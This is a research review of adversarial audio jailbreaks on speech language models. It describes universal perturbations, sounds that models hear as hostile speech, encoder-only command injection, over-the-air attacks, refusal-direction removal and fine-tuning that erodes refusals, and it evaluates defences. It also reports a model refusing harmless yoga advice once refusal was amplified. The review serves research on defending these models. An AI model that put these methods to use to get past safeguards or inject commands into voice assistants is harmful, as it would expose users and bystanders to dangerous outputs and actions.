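In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) adapted the image attack by Qi and colleagues to sound. They optimised recordings to make the smaller version of SALMONN more likely to produce the same 66 hateful sentences that the image attack had used. Each of their 178 experiments made and tested one adversarial recording. The full test set was 140 typed requests that SALMONN had refused, 20 in each of seven categories. On requests for hateful material about the groups that the sentences insult, success reached 65%, or 13 requests out of 20. Some recordings also worked on subjects that the sentences did not cover. SALMONN still answered most of a set of simple reasoning questions correctly, so the recordings had not just broken the model.

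The team also wanted a sound that an attacker could attach to any recording. They optimised a short burst of noise on four recordings at once, then added it to the start of a fifth. Success averaged 28.3% across the five choices of held-out recording. A clip optimised on all five recordings and played alone succeeded 40% of the time, while unoptimised random noise succeeded 8% of the time. The clip optimised on all five also produced toxic replies to 14 of 24 harmless prompts.

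These figures are weak evidence that the clip can make SALMONN give dangerous instructions. The clip's published percentages are consistent with a test on 60 requests, which is the number in the three categories about hate, the same subject as the original sentences. The automated judge also counted rude language, false claims and political opinions as successes, so the clip could have succeeded by making SALMONN hostile without getting it to say anything useful to a criminal.

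*GRM* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It split the 520 AdvBench requests, read aloud by a synthesiser, into a set for building one universal perturbation per model and a test set of about 100. Each test request got one try, and Llama Guard 3 judged the reply.

| Model | Spoken request alone | With universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 19.2% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 19.2% | 87.5% |
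| LLaMA-Omni2 | 26.0% | 81.7% |
| MERaLiON-2 | 6.7% | 92.3% |

On Qwen2-Audio, random noise of the same strength raised the rate only to 21.2%. Chen and colleagues had reached 32.0% on that model with a universal sound, so the attack had improved a great deal, unless the different judge explains much of the gap. In one failed case, the model opened its reply as the attack intended but then gave harmless advice on making a short film, which shows why a judge has to read beyond the first line.

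The *GRM* figures deserve less weight as evidence about sound because the attack changes the spectrogram instead of the waveform. Neighbouring columns of a spectrogram describe overlapping stretches of sound, so some of the successful edited spectrograms may not exactly match any possible recording.

### Noise that a model transcribes as speech

SALMONN's speech encoder comes from Whisper, so Gupta and colleagues could use Whisper to log transcripts of each recording during the optimisation. Most of the added sound would seem like noise to people, but Whisper often transcribed it as words. It first transcribed one song clip as two words of the lyrics, but soon transcribed it as a first-person declaration of bigotry. A second network inside SALMONN, which labels kinds of sound, also increasingly put "speech" among its top labels. The team concluded that the optimisation had in effect added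 a hostile character to the audio, and that the language model then continued in that role.

That cannot be the whole explanation. The team found the song most effective at the last logged stage, where its transcript was a harmless phrase repeated twice. When the researchers limited how noticeable the added sound could be, the transcripts stayed correct, yet the attacks still succeeded 7% to 40% of the time. The lowest rate is no better than that of random noise, but the highest is well above it.

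A filter that checks only a transcript of the input would miss these sounds. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes checking transcripts of both the input and the model's reply in voice mode. The check on the reply does not depend on recognising the attack, so it could still catch a harmful answer.

### From one model to another

Sounds built for one model usually do much worse on another. In *SpeechGuard*, transfer averaged about 8% between models that shared an encoder. *GRM* also reports a drop for most pairs of models. The perturbation built on Qwen2.5-Omni is a partial exception, succeeding 71.2% of the time on LLaMA-Omni2 and 70.2% on MERaLiON-2. It was also the most disruptive, raising the word error rate on ordinary speech from 11% to 43% for LLaMA-Omni2 and from 5% to 29% for MERaLiON-2, so a user might well notice that something was wrong.

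Researchers have tested transfer more thoroughly with images. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 models that take images and text. Every image they optimised overcame the refusals of the model it was optimised on, even for requests not used in the optimisation. Images optimised on a single model had little or no effect on any other, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on the rest.

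Adversarial pictures transferred only between near-copies of a model. When models started from identical parts and trained on overlapping data, a picture built on one raised the others' scores for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on its own model. Nothing transferred between another pair that also started from identical parts but trained differently. The developers trained one model's connector and language model together from the start, but trained the other's connector alone first. Schaeffer and colleagues got strong transfer to most targets by attacking eight near-copies at once, but an attacker targeting a closed commercial system is unlikely to have eight near-copies of it.

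### Why does the connector get in the way?

A follow-up, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offers an explanation that starts from a simple case. Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Suppose a second network stores the same information as the first in different coordinates. Its internal vector is $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ instead of $\phi(x)$, and its output weights are $Q^{T}w$ instead of $w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to $x$ that fools one fools the other. But adding the same vector $\delta$ to both internal vectors changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. These changes are equal only if $\delta$ and $Q\delta$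 have the same component along $w$.

If $Q$ is a random rotation, the strongest attack of a given size on the first network is as likely to push the second the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect, as a fraction of the original, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where $H$ is the length of the internal vector. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width of Qwen-7B, this comes to 1.2%.

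Real models differ by more than a rotation, as the paper acknowledges, but its experiments with soft prompts support the same conclusion. A soft prompt built on one language model mostly had no effect on an unrelated model of the same width. Soft prompts transferred consistently among 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. The internal vectors of any two of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models.

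Two speech systems built on the same frozen language model share its embedding space exactly, so a soft prompt that works on one will work on the other if the rest of the input is the same. Freezing makes embedding attacks more portable because it prevents the differences that fine-tuning might have introduced between the two systems.

An attacker with only a loudspeaker has to produce those vectors through a connector, which differs from system to system. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports that no two image systems in its comparison placed the same pictures in similar positions after the connector. When the researchers optimised the connector's output directly, the attacks did transfer. This suggests that the obstacle to transfer is the connector, which developers train anew for each system, rather than the frozen part.

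The theory's categories are less clear than its mathematics. It predicts that attacks on a model's input data will transfer and attacks on its internal vectors will not. It classes pictures with the internal vectors because the language model at the core learned from text, but pictures are also input data. How to class sound is even less clear, since a sound that a model interprets as words might transfer as words do. Gupta and colleagues raised this possibility after seeing the transcripts, but they tested only SALMONN.

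### Attacking a shared encoder

Many developers build speech systems on a public encoder, often a version of Whisper, and keep the rest secret. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) studied how much an attacker could do with the encoder alone, without using the language model's weights or gradients. For each of three phrases (a wake phrase, a security command and a threat), they built one universal perturbation that made the encoder's output for any recording resemble its output for a voice speaking the phrase.

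They then added each perturbation to 1,000 recordings from each of three speech collections not used in the optimisation, and gave the results to Qwen2-Audio. On average, the model's output matched the target 72.8% of the time for the wake phrase, 92.6% for the command and 91.5% for the threat. Random noise never produced any of the three phrases.

The worry about shared encoders follows from the order of the parts. Write $e$ for the encoder, $k$ for a connector, $x$ for an ordinary recording and $t$ for a recording of the chosen phrase. If the attacker finds a perturbation $\delta$ such that

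$$e(x + \delta) \approx e(t)$$

then $k(e(x + \delta))$ should also be close to $k(e(t))$, whichever connector a developer has trained, unless that connector magnifies small differences. Every system with that encoder would then receive roughly the vectors it receives when someone speaks the phrase. This avoids the obstacle that connectors pose for other attacks. Systems that freeze the encoder along with the backbone, such as the linear bridge between Whisper and Gemma, would be the most exposed, because their encoder is identical to the public one.

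This argument has not yet been tested. Ziv and colleagues tested only one model, so they did not show that the same sound works on two systems. The encoder in that model began as Whisper, but Qwen2-Audio's developers trained it further, so a sound built on the public version of Whisper might not work on it.

The attack also does less to refusals than the paper suggests when it calls the language model's safety training insufficient against an attacker who controls the encoder. An attack counted as a success if the model output a particular phrase, and none of the three phrases was a request for harmful information. If the perturbation imitated a harmful request, the language model would receive something close to ordinary speech and should refuse about as often as when a person speaks the same request. The encoder-only image attack by Shayegani and colleagues worked because refusals did not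 cover dangerous pictures. For voice assistants, the more direct danger is a false command, which may be harmless as text and harmful only because the user never gave it.

### Attacks that do transfer

Newer image attacks have made some progress in transferring between models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* describes an image built on one open model and tested on five others. Average success on AdvBench rose from 6.0% without an attack to 52.2% with it. On three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, average success rose from 20% to 32% on a set of requests that left out the most harmful ones.

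The attack also rewords the request, so the picture accounts for only part of its success. On four of the open models, the rewording alone succeeded about a quarter of the time, mostly on one model with weak refusals, compared with 57.6% for the rewording and the picture together. The paper doesn't report results for rewording alone on the commercial models, so the picture's share of that 12-point rise is unknown. Still, the result rules out the general claim that optimised images cannot transfer, a claim Schaeffer and colleagues were careful not to make.

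An attacker who cannot see a model's weights may do better with a persuasive script than with optimised noise. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) converted text jailbreaks to speech and tested them on several models that accept both text and speech. Two methods had average success rates of 71% and 58%, higher than those of the attacks designed for audio in the same comparison.

### Through a loudspeaker

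Playing a sound in a room changes it. The loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, echoes overlap with the original, and the recording starts at an unpredictable moment. An attack that depends on exact sample values may fail, even if a listener would notice no difference.

Gupta and colleagues played nine of their adversarial recordings, which they had not designed for playback, through a loudspeaker in a quiet place and recorded them on a phone. Average success fell from 30.0% to 12.8%. The most effective of the nine fell furthest, from 56.7% to 13.4%. They call the remaining success considerable, but random noise had reached 8% success without any playback, so only a small part of it clearly comes from the optimisation.

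*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, shows how much preparing a sound for playback can matter. The team used white-box access to Qwen2-Audio to build sounds that made the model output a wake phrase or a command to act on the user's behalf. The sounds worked every time as digital files. When the team played a sound from a laptop and recorded it on a phone, success was 0% for sounds optimised only as files and 100% for the version best prepared for playback. The model also produced the wake phrase every time even when its instructions told it to ignore background noise.

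The 0% shows that a digital success rate can be useless for predicting success in a room. The 100% is weak evidence because it comes from only ten replies. Even if those were independent, a sound with a true success rate of 74% would succeed ten times in a row about one time in 20. The replies also don't show whether the sound would work in other rooms, at other distances or on other devices, which the paper does not compare. As in the encoder-only study, success meant getting the model to produce a phrase. The model had no calendar or bank account to act on, and the test did not involve refusals.

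A second attack in the same study aimed only to stop the model from understanding people, and needed only the encoder. When the adversarial sound played alongside recorded speech from the laptop, the model's output had an average perplexity of about 14, compared with 3 under random noise of similar strength and 1 with no added noise. Results varied widely between recordings.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that such attacks matter more than jailbreaks, because a jailbreak usually shows harmful text only to the person who asked for it, while a sound in a public place can reach strangers' devices. Their argument is persuasive for assistants that can spend money or delete files. But the attacker would normally have to build the sound without access to the weights of the models those devices use, and the study leaves transfer to other models for future work.

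### Commercial voice systems

The companies that run closed voice systems publish little about optimised sound. OpenAI reported in its August 2024 system card that GPT-4o's refusals carried over well from text to speech. In its safety tests, 99% of the model's replies to typed prompts and 100% of its replies to spoken ones were not unsafe. The spoken tests used a synthetic voice, and OpenAI noted that background noise or several people talking at once might change the results. In a passage of the card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a database of companies' policy documents, OpenAI also mentions "anecdotal evidence of decreases in safety robustness" with noise, echoes and poor-quality audio, but gives no rates.

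OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026), which covers the company's newer voice models, lists "audio-specific perturbations" among the subjects its testers covered. They tested the models without the surrounding safeguards, and OpenAI says later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust. The card does not report how often any perturbation worked, or whether testers optimised sounds with gradients. In the finished product, separate checks run on the user's speech and the model's reply during the conversation, and can interrupt the reply or end the call. An outside attacker would have to get past those checks as well as the model's refusals.

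Independent tests of closed systems have mostly changed how requests are spoken. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) altered the tone of spoken requests and got harmful answers from GPT-4o for 15 of 95 (16%), compared with about 2% for control recordings of the same words. On Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate was 21.2%, compared with about 3% for the controls. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports a rate of 96.3% on JailbreakBench requests to GPT-4o Realtime. It changed both the wording and the delivery of an existing attack that had already reached 87%.

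The gap between 16% and 96% on versions of GPT-4o is due more to the tests than to the model. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* warns that studies in this field use different requests, numbers of attempts and definitions of success, which makes it hard to tell which attacks would work in practice. The best evidence on optimised noise against a closed system is still the transfer test by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-Audio sometimes repeated a fixed sentence and never gave a harmful answer. OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network on text, images and sound, so none of these results is direct evidence about frozen backbones.

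## What happens inside the model when refusal fails?

An attack's success rate measures how often the model gives harmful answers but does not show where in the computation refusal failed. Researchers who have a model's weights can record the vectors that each layer produces, change them, and check whether the model still refuses. Most of this work builds on the finding that, in text models, the internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests differ along a consistent direction that controls refusal.

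### Finding and removing a refusal direction

A language model keeps one running vector for each input position, and every layer adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded these vectors at the positions just before the reply. At each layer they averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

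$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

This gives one candidate direction per layer and position. The team used a smaller set of instructions to choose the candidate that best controlled refusal. To remove the direction from a vector $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

For example, if $x$ is (3, 4) and $\hat r$ is (1, 0), then $x'$ is (0, 4), and the rest of the vector is unchanged. They could also do the opposite and add $r$ to the vectors of a harmless instruction.

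In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Later work complicates this picture. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes one 2025 study that found families of directions that can control refusal, and another that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

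### The same test on speech

Foo and Lee applied the method to five audio models to test whether refusal of spoken requests depends on the audio parts or on the language model. They used 588 harmful requests in 14 categories, paired each with a harmless request on the same subject, and had a synthetic voice read all of them. In the main test, they fitted the directions on ten categories and measured the effect on the other four. Unlike Arditi's team, they removed the direction at one place at a time to see where refusal depended on it.

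Their measure is a refusal margin, which compares two lists of words that could open the reply. Words such as "Sorry" suggest a refusal, and words such as "Sure" suggest an answer. If $z_t$ is the model's score for word $t$, the margin is

$$G = \log \sum_{t \in \text{refusal}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \text{answer}} e^{z_t}$$

Harmful requests had an average margin of 6.85 in Qwen2.5-Omni, which makes the refusal openers about 940 times as probable as the answering ones. Removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the margin by 7.10, leaving the two sets of openers nearly equally probable. Removing the corresponding direction at the connector lowered it by only 0.013, and removing 16 directions there at once lowered it by only 0.14. Across the model's layers, the effect of removing the direction was small at layer 8 (−0.10), peaked at layer 17 (−9.19) and was still large near the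 end.

Blanking the encoder's output lowered the margin by 4.7 in a small test, so the connector still matters to refusal. It evidently passes on the information the later layers need, but in a form that removing one averaged direction cannot disrupt. Foo and Lee do not rule out a refusal mechanism spread across the audio parts.

They also fitted a direction on the same requests given to the language model as text, bypassing the encoder. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech reproduced 0.99 of the effect of removing the direction fitted on speech. In the reverse test, removing the speech direction while the model processed text reproduced 0.73 of the text direction's effect. Typed and spoken requests therefore seem to trigger refusal largely through the same part of the model. All the recordings were word-for-word readings, so Qwen2.5-Omni may in effect transcribe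 the speech internally and then refuse the text.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Margin before removal | Change in margin | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

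In every model, removing the direction in the middle or late layers had far more effect than removing it where audio enters. But a lower margin did not always produce a harmful answer. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio started with high margins, so a drop of six or eight points may still have left them leaning towards refusal. The starting margins and the changes come from separate runs, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate of the margin after removal. The figures for Audio Flamingo 3 are less reliable because the researchers fitted and tested its direction on the same 41 requests.

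The size of the effect also depends on the harmless requests used for comparison. Foo and Lee generated these from templates, while the harmful requests were ordinary commands, so the direction partly captures a difference in phrasing. When they refitted the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, which is still a roughly sixfold change in the odds of a refusal opener. The effect was again far larger at layer 16 than at layer 8, so its location is better established than its strength.

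### What this implies for a frozen backbone

If refusal depends on a signal in the middle and late layers, freezing preserves the weights that turn a harmful request into that signal, but it does not ensure that every harmful input produces it. An attacker would only need a sound that is converted into input vectors for the backbone that leave the signal weak. The unchanged layers would then start an answer.

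Foo and Lee did not test this, because they edited the internal vectors directly and used ordinary speech. An edited internal state may be one that no real input can produce, as Mishra and colleagues showed for text. Of the five models, Foo and Lee describe only DeSTA2.5-Audio as frozen, but it also receives a transcript, so its refusals may come from the text alone. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the match between text and speech shows a shared mechanism, but the researchers did not check whether the same direction existed before audio training.

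Arditi's team has more direct evidence that an input can suppress the signal while the weights stay fixed. They added an adversarial text suffix to 128 harmful instructions for a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters. The vectors' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that collect information from other positions. The eight heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This fits the account by Petrov and colleagues, in which added vectors take attention away from the request. The result comes from one suffix and one model.

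*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* reports a similar shift for speech in Qwen2-Audio, without any optimised sound. Requests averaged +0.42 along the refusal direction in a neutral voice, −0.18 in fast speech and −0.31 in a panicked voice. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it does not show that the shift caused any harmful answers.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 refused all 63 harmful requests when they were given as text, but only about 16% of them when they were given with a jailbreak image. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that such images shift the model's internal vectors in a consistent direction. Weakening or strengthening this shift changed the model's tendency to refuse, so the shift appears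 to be part of why refusal fails.

### Does the model still recognise the harm?

An attack could hide the harmful request from the model, or the model could detect the harm and answer anyway. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, looked for signs of each in six audio models. They took harmful recordings that had drawn unsafe answers and trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish them from harmless recordings. The classifiers became increasingly accurate in the middle and late layers, while the models assigned almost no probability to words that begin a refusal. The team concludes that the models still represent the risk but fail to turn it into a refusal.

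Both parts of this evidence have weaknesses. The recordings had already drawn unsafe answers, so a low probability of refusal in the last layers is almost guaranteed. The classifiers may have detected something other than harm, because the attacks included altered sound, several languages and conversations between several speakers. If the harmless recordings were plain speech, a classifier could learn to recognise any of these features instead.

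Information can also be present in a layer without affecting the reply. In Foo and Lee's experiments, a score along the fitted direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, but removing the direction there barely changed the margin. When they removed the directions from layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01, so these layers matter jointly. Later layers may compensate when only one layer loses the signal, but layer 15 has a large effect of its own, so this test cannot establish whether they do.

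### Losing refusals through harmless training

A model can lose the refusal signal without any attack. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) froze the audio encoders of three models instead of the language models. They trained the language models on harmless spoken questions, using low-rank adapters, and then tested the models on the AdvBench requests.

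The worst result came from Kimi-Audio, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers trained it on innocuous questions, choosing the quarter whose transcripts were closest in meaning to harmful requests. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 87.1%. After training on a random quarter, the rate was 5.4%. In a related selection based on audio features, one of the closest matches to a request for hacking instructions was a question about when the polio vaccine was developed.

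Roh and colleagues trained one version of Audio Flamingo 3 on recordings of questions and another on transcripts of the same questions. Training on recordings raised the rate of harmful answers from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training on transcripts lowered it to 2.1%. The average strength of the refusal signal at layer 26 dropped from about 186 to 34 after training on recordings, but stayed close to its original level after training on transcripts.

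They propose that the connector compresses speech into a region far from the text vectors on which the model learned to refuse. If so, training on text stays within the region that refusal training covered, while training on audio changes how the model behaves outside it. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the distance from their results and did not measure it. Distance at the input may also matter less than it seems, because a model's layers can bring non-text vectors closer to text, as Lee and colleagues saw with images in the frozen GLM-5.2.

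In Qwen2.5-Omni, by contrast, training on transcripts led to more harmful answers (16.4%) than training on recordings (9.4%). Roh and colleagues attribute this to a connector that keeps audio closer to text. They also report that text training suppressed the refusal signal more deeply, but in their figures the signal is about 42 after text training and 37 after audio training, which would mean audio training suppressed it slightly more. The direction used to measure the signal is unreliable in any case, because the original model complied with only one of the 520 requests used to compute it.

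The models could still refuse. The team took one badly affected version of each model, which had given harmful answers to between 24% and 66% of the AdvBench requests. A written instruction to decline harmful requests reduced those rates to between 0% and 0.6%. Scores on a reasoning test changed by about five points at most, so general deterioration does not explain the harmful answers.

These results support freezing in one respect, because a strictly frozen backbone cannot lose refusals through further training. But if the explanation about Audio Flamingo 3 is right, a frozen model also never learns to refuse in the region where its connector places speech, so it has to rely on refusals learned from text carrying over to speech.

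### Where does an adversarial sound act?

None of the audio experiments above traced the refusal direction through a model while it processed a gradient-optimised sound. The closest study, *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), audited one existing attack on Qwen2-Audio, which adds sound to spoken requests. The model gave harmful answers to the 520 requests 0.8% of the time without the added sound and 76.7% of the time with it. The team then removed parts of the added sound, leaving the speech untouched, to see which parts the attack needed.

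The experiments do not establish whether the attack depends on high frequencies. When the researchers divided the spectrum into eight bands, removing the highest band cut the success rate to 5.4%. But that band also held much of the added sound's energy, and energy alone predicted the ranking of the bands by effect almost perfectly. When the researchers redrew the bands to hold equal energy, removing any one of them cut the success rate to between 7% and 16%. A finer division again pointed to a narrow band near the top, but there was no control to show whether its frequency was the reason.

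The attack thus seems to need most of its parts together. A simple message in one frequency range is therefore unlikely to explain it, although a message could still be spread over the whole range. Different patterns can also produce the effect. In a pilot with 20 requests, the researchers built new sounds confined to random halves of the spectrogram, and these succeeded 86% of the time on average.

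The researchers measured how far removing each band moved the model's vectors at the audio positions. Larger movements were associated with failed attacks, and the association was stronger in deeper layers, even after controlling for each band's energy. This suggests that the later layers reflect the parts of the sound that matter to the attack, but it does not show where the attack takes effect.

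To test for a cause, the team copied audio vectors from a successful attack, one layer at a time, into a run in which part of the added sound was missing. With 12 recordings, this restored the attack 83% of the time at the connector's output and never from layer 18 onwards. Later layers could still matter to the attack. Copying fails there because other positions have already collected information from the damaged audio, and replacing the audio vectors doesn't change it. Chen, Kim and colleagues list measuring the refusal direction as a possible next step.

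### Do discrete tokens keep more of the refusals?

If unfamiliar vectors cause the problem, a model that converts sound into tokens from a fixed set might preserve its refusals better. Peng and colleagues argue for this design after comparing three models in JALMBench. The table shows how often plain harmful requests succeeded.

| Model | Audio input | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | 9.6% | 58.9% |
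| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete | 18.7% | 19.5% or 26.4% |

The paper gives two different spoken figures for GLM-4-Voice, so the gap between its typed and spoken rates is either about one point or nearly eight. Qwen2-Audio, which uses continuous vectors, has an even smaller gap and the lowest rates of the three, so the table is poor evidence for discrete tokens.

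The researchers also mapped the models' final-layer vectors. In LLaMA-Omni, harmless, harmful and adversarial speech formed one cluster, while harmful and harmless typed requests stayed well separated. In Qwen2-Audio, the three kinds of speech were separate. In GLM-4-Voice, speech and text overlapped. Such maps distort distances, but LLaMA-Omni's map is consistent with its success rates. Its later layers apparently do not distinguish harmful from harmless speech as they do with text.

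The two designs differ little in the wider benchmark. The three open models with discrete tokens averaged 25% on plain spoken requests, and the seven with continuous vectors averaged 26%. The continuous models varied far more, from 7.3% to 58.9%, so training probably matters more than the form of the input. GLM-4-Voice was also trained on interleaved speech and text, which could explain its close match even if the discrete tokens had no effect.

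The main theoretical advantage of discrete tokens is that an attacker cannot reach the points between them. Plain requests do not test this advantage, which would only show up against optimised sound.

### Unfamiliar vectors or a hidden message?

A sound might overcome refusals in two ways. It may give the backbone vectors that fall outside the range safety training covered, so that the refusal signal never forms properly. Or it may carry a message that people do not hear but the model interprets as words, such as an instruction to play a hostile character.

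If unfamiliar vectors are enough, inputs with no message should also change how often a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested this with plain white images in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026). A blank image clearly changed the refusal threshold in 17 of 22 settings, which covered 17 models. With the blank image, a version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3% of harmful requests, down from 61.8%. Photographs had much the same effect, while neutral text of the same length mostly did not.

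In one model, Zhang and colleagues took the internal change that the blank image caused and added it to 100 text-only requests, which produced 21 more refusals. A random change of the same size had no such effect. The image contained no message that could explain these results. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that meaningless noise changed refusal rates in audio models.

Unfamiliar inputs do not reliably weaken refusals. The blank image made models stricter in ten settings and more permissive in seven. Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful spoken request in its behavioural test, and random noise almost never defeated the models in *SpeechGuard*. When Shayegani and colleagues made images with vectors unlike those of real pictures, their attack nearly stopped working. Gaps in safety training may explain why harmful inputs exist, but an attacker still has to find those inputs.

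The hidden-message explanation makes predictions that are easier to check. If it is right, typing the message beside the request should weaken refusals about as much as the sound does, and the sound should work on any other model that interprets it as the same words. Ziv and colleagues showed that such messages are possible by making Qwen2-Audio output chosen phrases that nobody had spoken. Gupta and colleagues found hostile text in transcripts of noise that had overcome SALMONN's refusals.

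Still, some of SALMONN's most effective audio had a harmless transcript, and adversarial sounds usually transfer poorly between models. These facts make it unlikely that readable words explain most of the attacks, but they don't rule out a message, because a transcript may miss cues that the language model uses. Both explanations can also be true of one recording, because a model may respond to unfamiliar vectors as if a hostile speaker had produced them.

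A strictly frozen backbone would make a good test case because a refusal direction fitted on typed requests before sound was added would still apply to text afterwards. Researchers could compare the refusal signal for an adversarial recording with the signal for its typed transcript. If the signal were strong for the transcript but weaker for the recording, the words alone could not explain the difference.

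## Which defences help, and do they require changing the backbone?

Developers can defend a speech system without changing the backbone's weights by altering the sound before it reaches the encoder, correcting the model's activations as it runs, or checking its inputs and outputs. Other defences train the model, often through low-rank adapters that leave the original weights in place. Many of these methods look very effective in published tests, but most of the tests are easier than a real attack would be.

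In the easier kind of test, researchers build adversarial recordings against the undefended model, switch the defence on and play the same recordings again. Write $H(x)$ for the probability that the undefended model gives a harmful answer to a sound $x$, and $H_D(x)$ for the same probability with the defence on. The researchers choose a sound $x^*$ that makes $H$ large and then measure $H_D(x^*)$. But an attacker who knows about the defence would look for the sound that makes $H_D$ itself as large as possible, and

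$$\max_x H_D(x) \ge H_D(x^*)$$

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. If adversarial recordings made before a defence was added rarely succeed against it, the defence works against those recordings, but new ones designed to get past it might still succeed.

### Before the sound reaches the encoder

The simplest defence adds faint random noise to every recording. Peri and colleagues reasoned that a speech encoder still works well on noisy audio, but that noise disturbs the precise values an adversarial change depends on. The table gives the attack success rates for their four models and the share of 100 harmless questions that the models answered helpfully.

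| Speech model | No noise | Faintest noise | Loudest noise | Helpful answers, no noise | Helpful answers, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 26% | Not reported |
| S-FlanT5, first trained to transcribe | 90.9% | 8.1% | 2.5% | 42% | 30–35% |
| S-Mistral | 93.8% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 79% | 70–71% |
| S-Mistral-FT | 93.9% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 81% | 69–73% |

The faintest noise had about as much energy as the adversarial changes and was enough to break most of them. On the two Mistral models, the attacks then succeeded rarely, about as often as random noise had without any attack.

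The team also tried an adaptive attack on one model, the S-FlanT5 that had first learned to transcribe. With the loudest defensive noise in place, the adaptive attack succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% for old recordings. But the attack had to be much louder. On average, the speech had ten times the energy of the attack's added sound, compared with a million times when there was no defence. A bystander might therefore notice something wrong, but a user attacking their own assistant would not care. The researchers say a longer search could raise the success rate further.

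Noise can also harm performance more than these helpfulness figures suggest. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) added noise to ordinary recordings for Qwen2-Audio, and the word error rate on clear speech rose from 2.64% to between 7.25% and 27.88%, depending on the noise level. They measured noise on a different scale from the Amazon team, so their noise may have been much louder.

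A more elaborate version runs the model on several noisy copies and compares the replies. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, used nine noisy copies and the original. Their system converts the ten replies to vectors, sorts them into two clusters and returns a typical reply from the larger one. This works only if noise already defeats the attack on most copies. Suppose each of nine copies independently produces a harmful answer with probability $p$. The chance that at least five do so is

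$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

which is 2% for $p = 0.2$ but 73% for $p = 0.6$. Voting makes a weak attack weaker and a strong attack stronger.

Su and colleagues designed the method for images and audio but tested it only on images. With one adversarial picture per model, average attack success fell from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5, and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL, where the attack rarely succeeded even without the defence. Scores on ordinary questions about pictures changed little. The method needs ten runs of the model for each answer, and the team did not report testing it against an adaptive attack.

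### A protective sound

An optimised signal can also make refusal more likely. In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) computed a universal perturbation for each model, which is one fixed change to the spectrogram, and added it to every input. They adjusted the perturbation using 50 harmful requests under three kinds of attack until the model tended to refuse.

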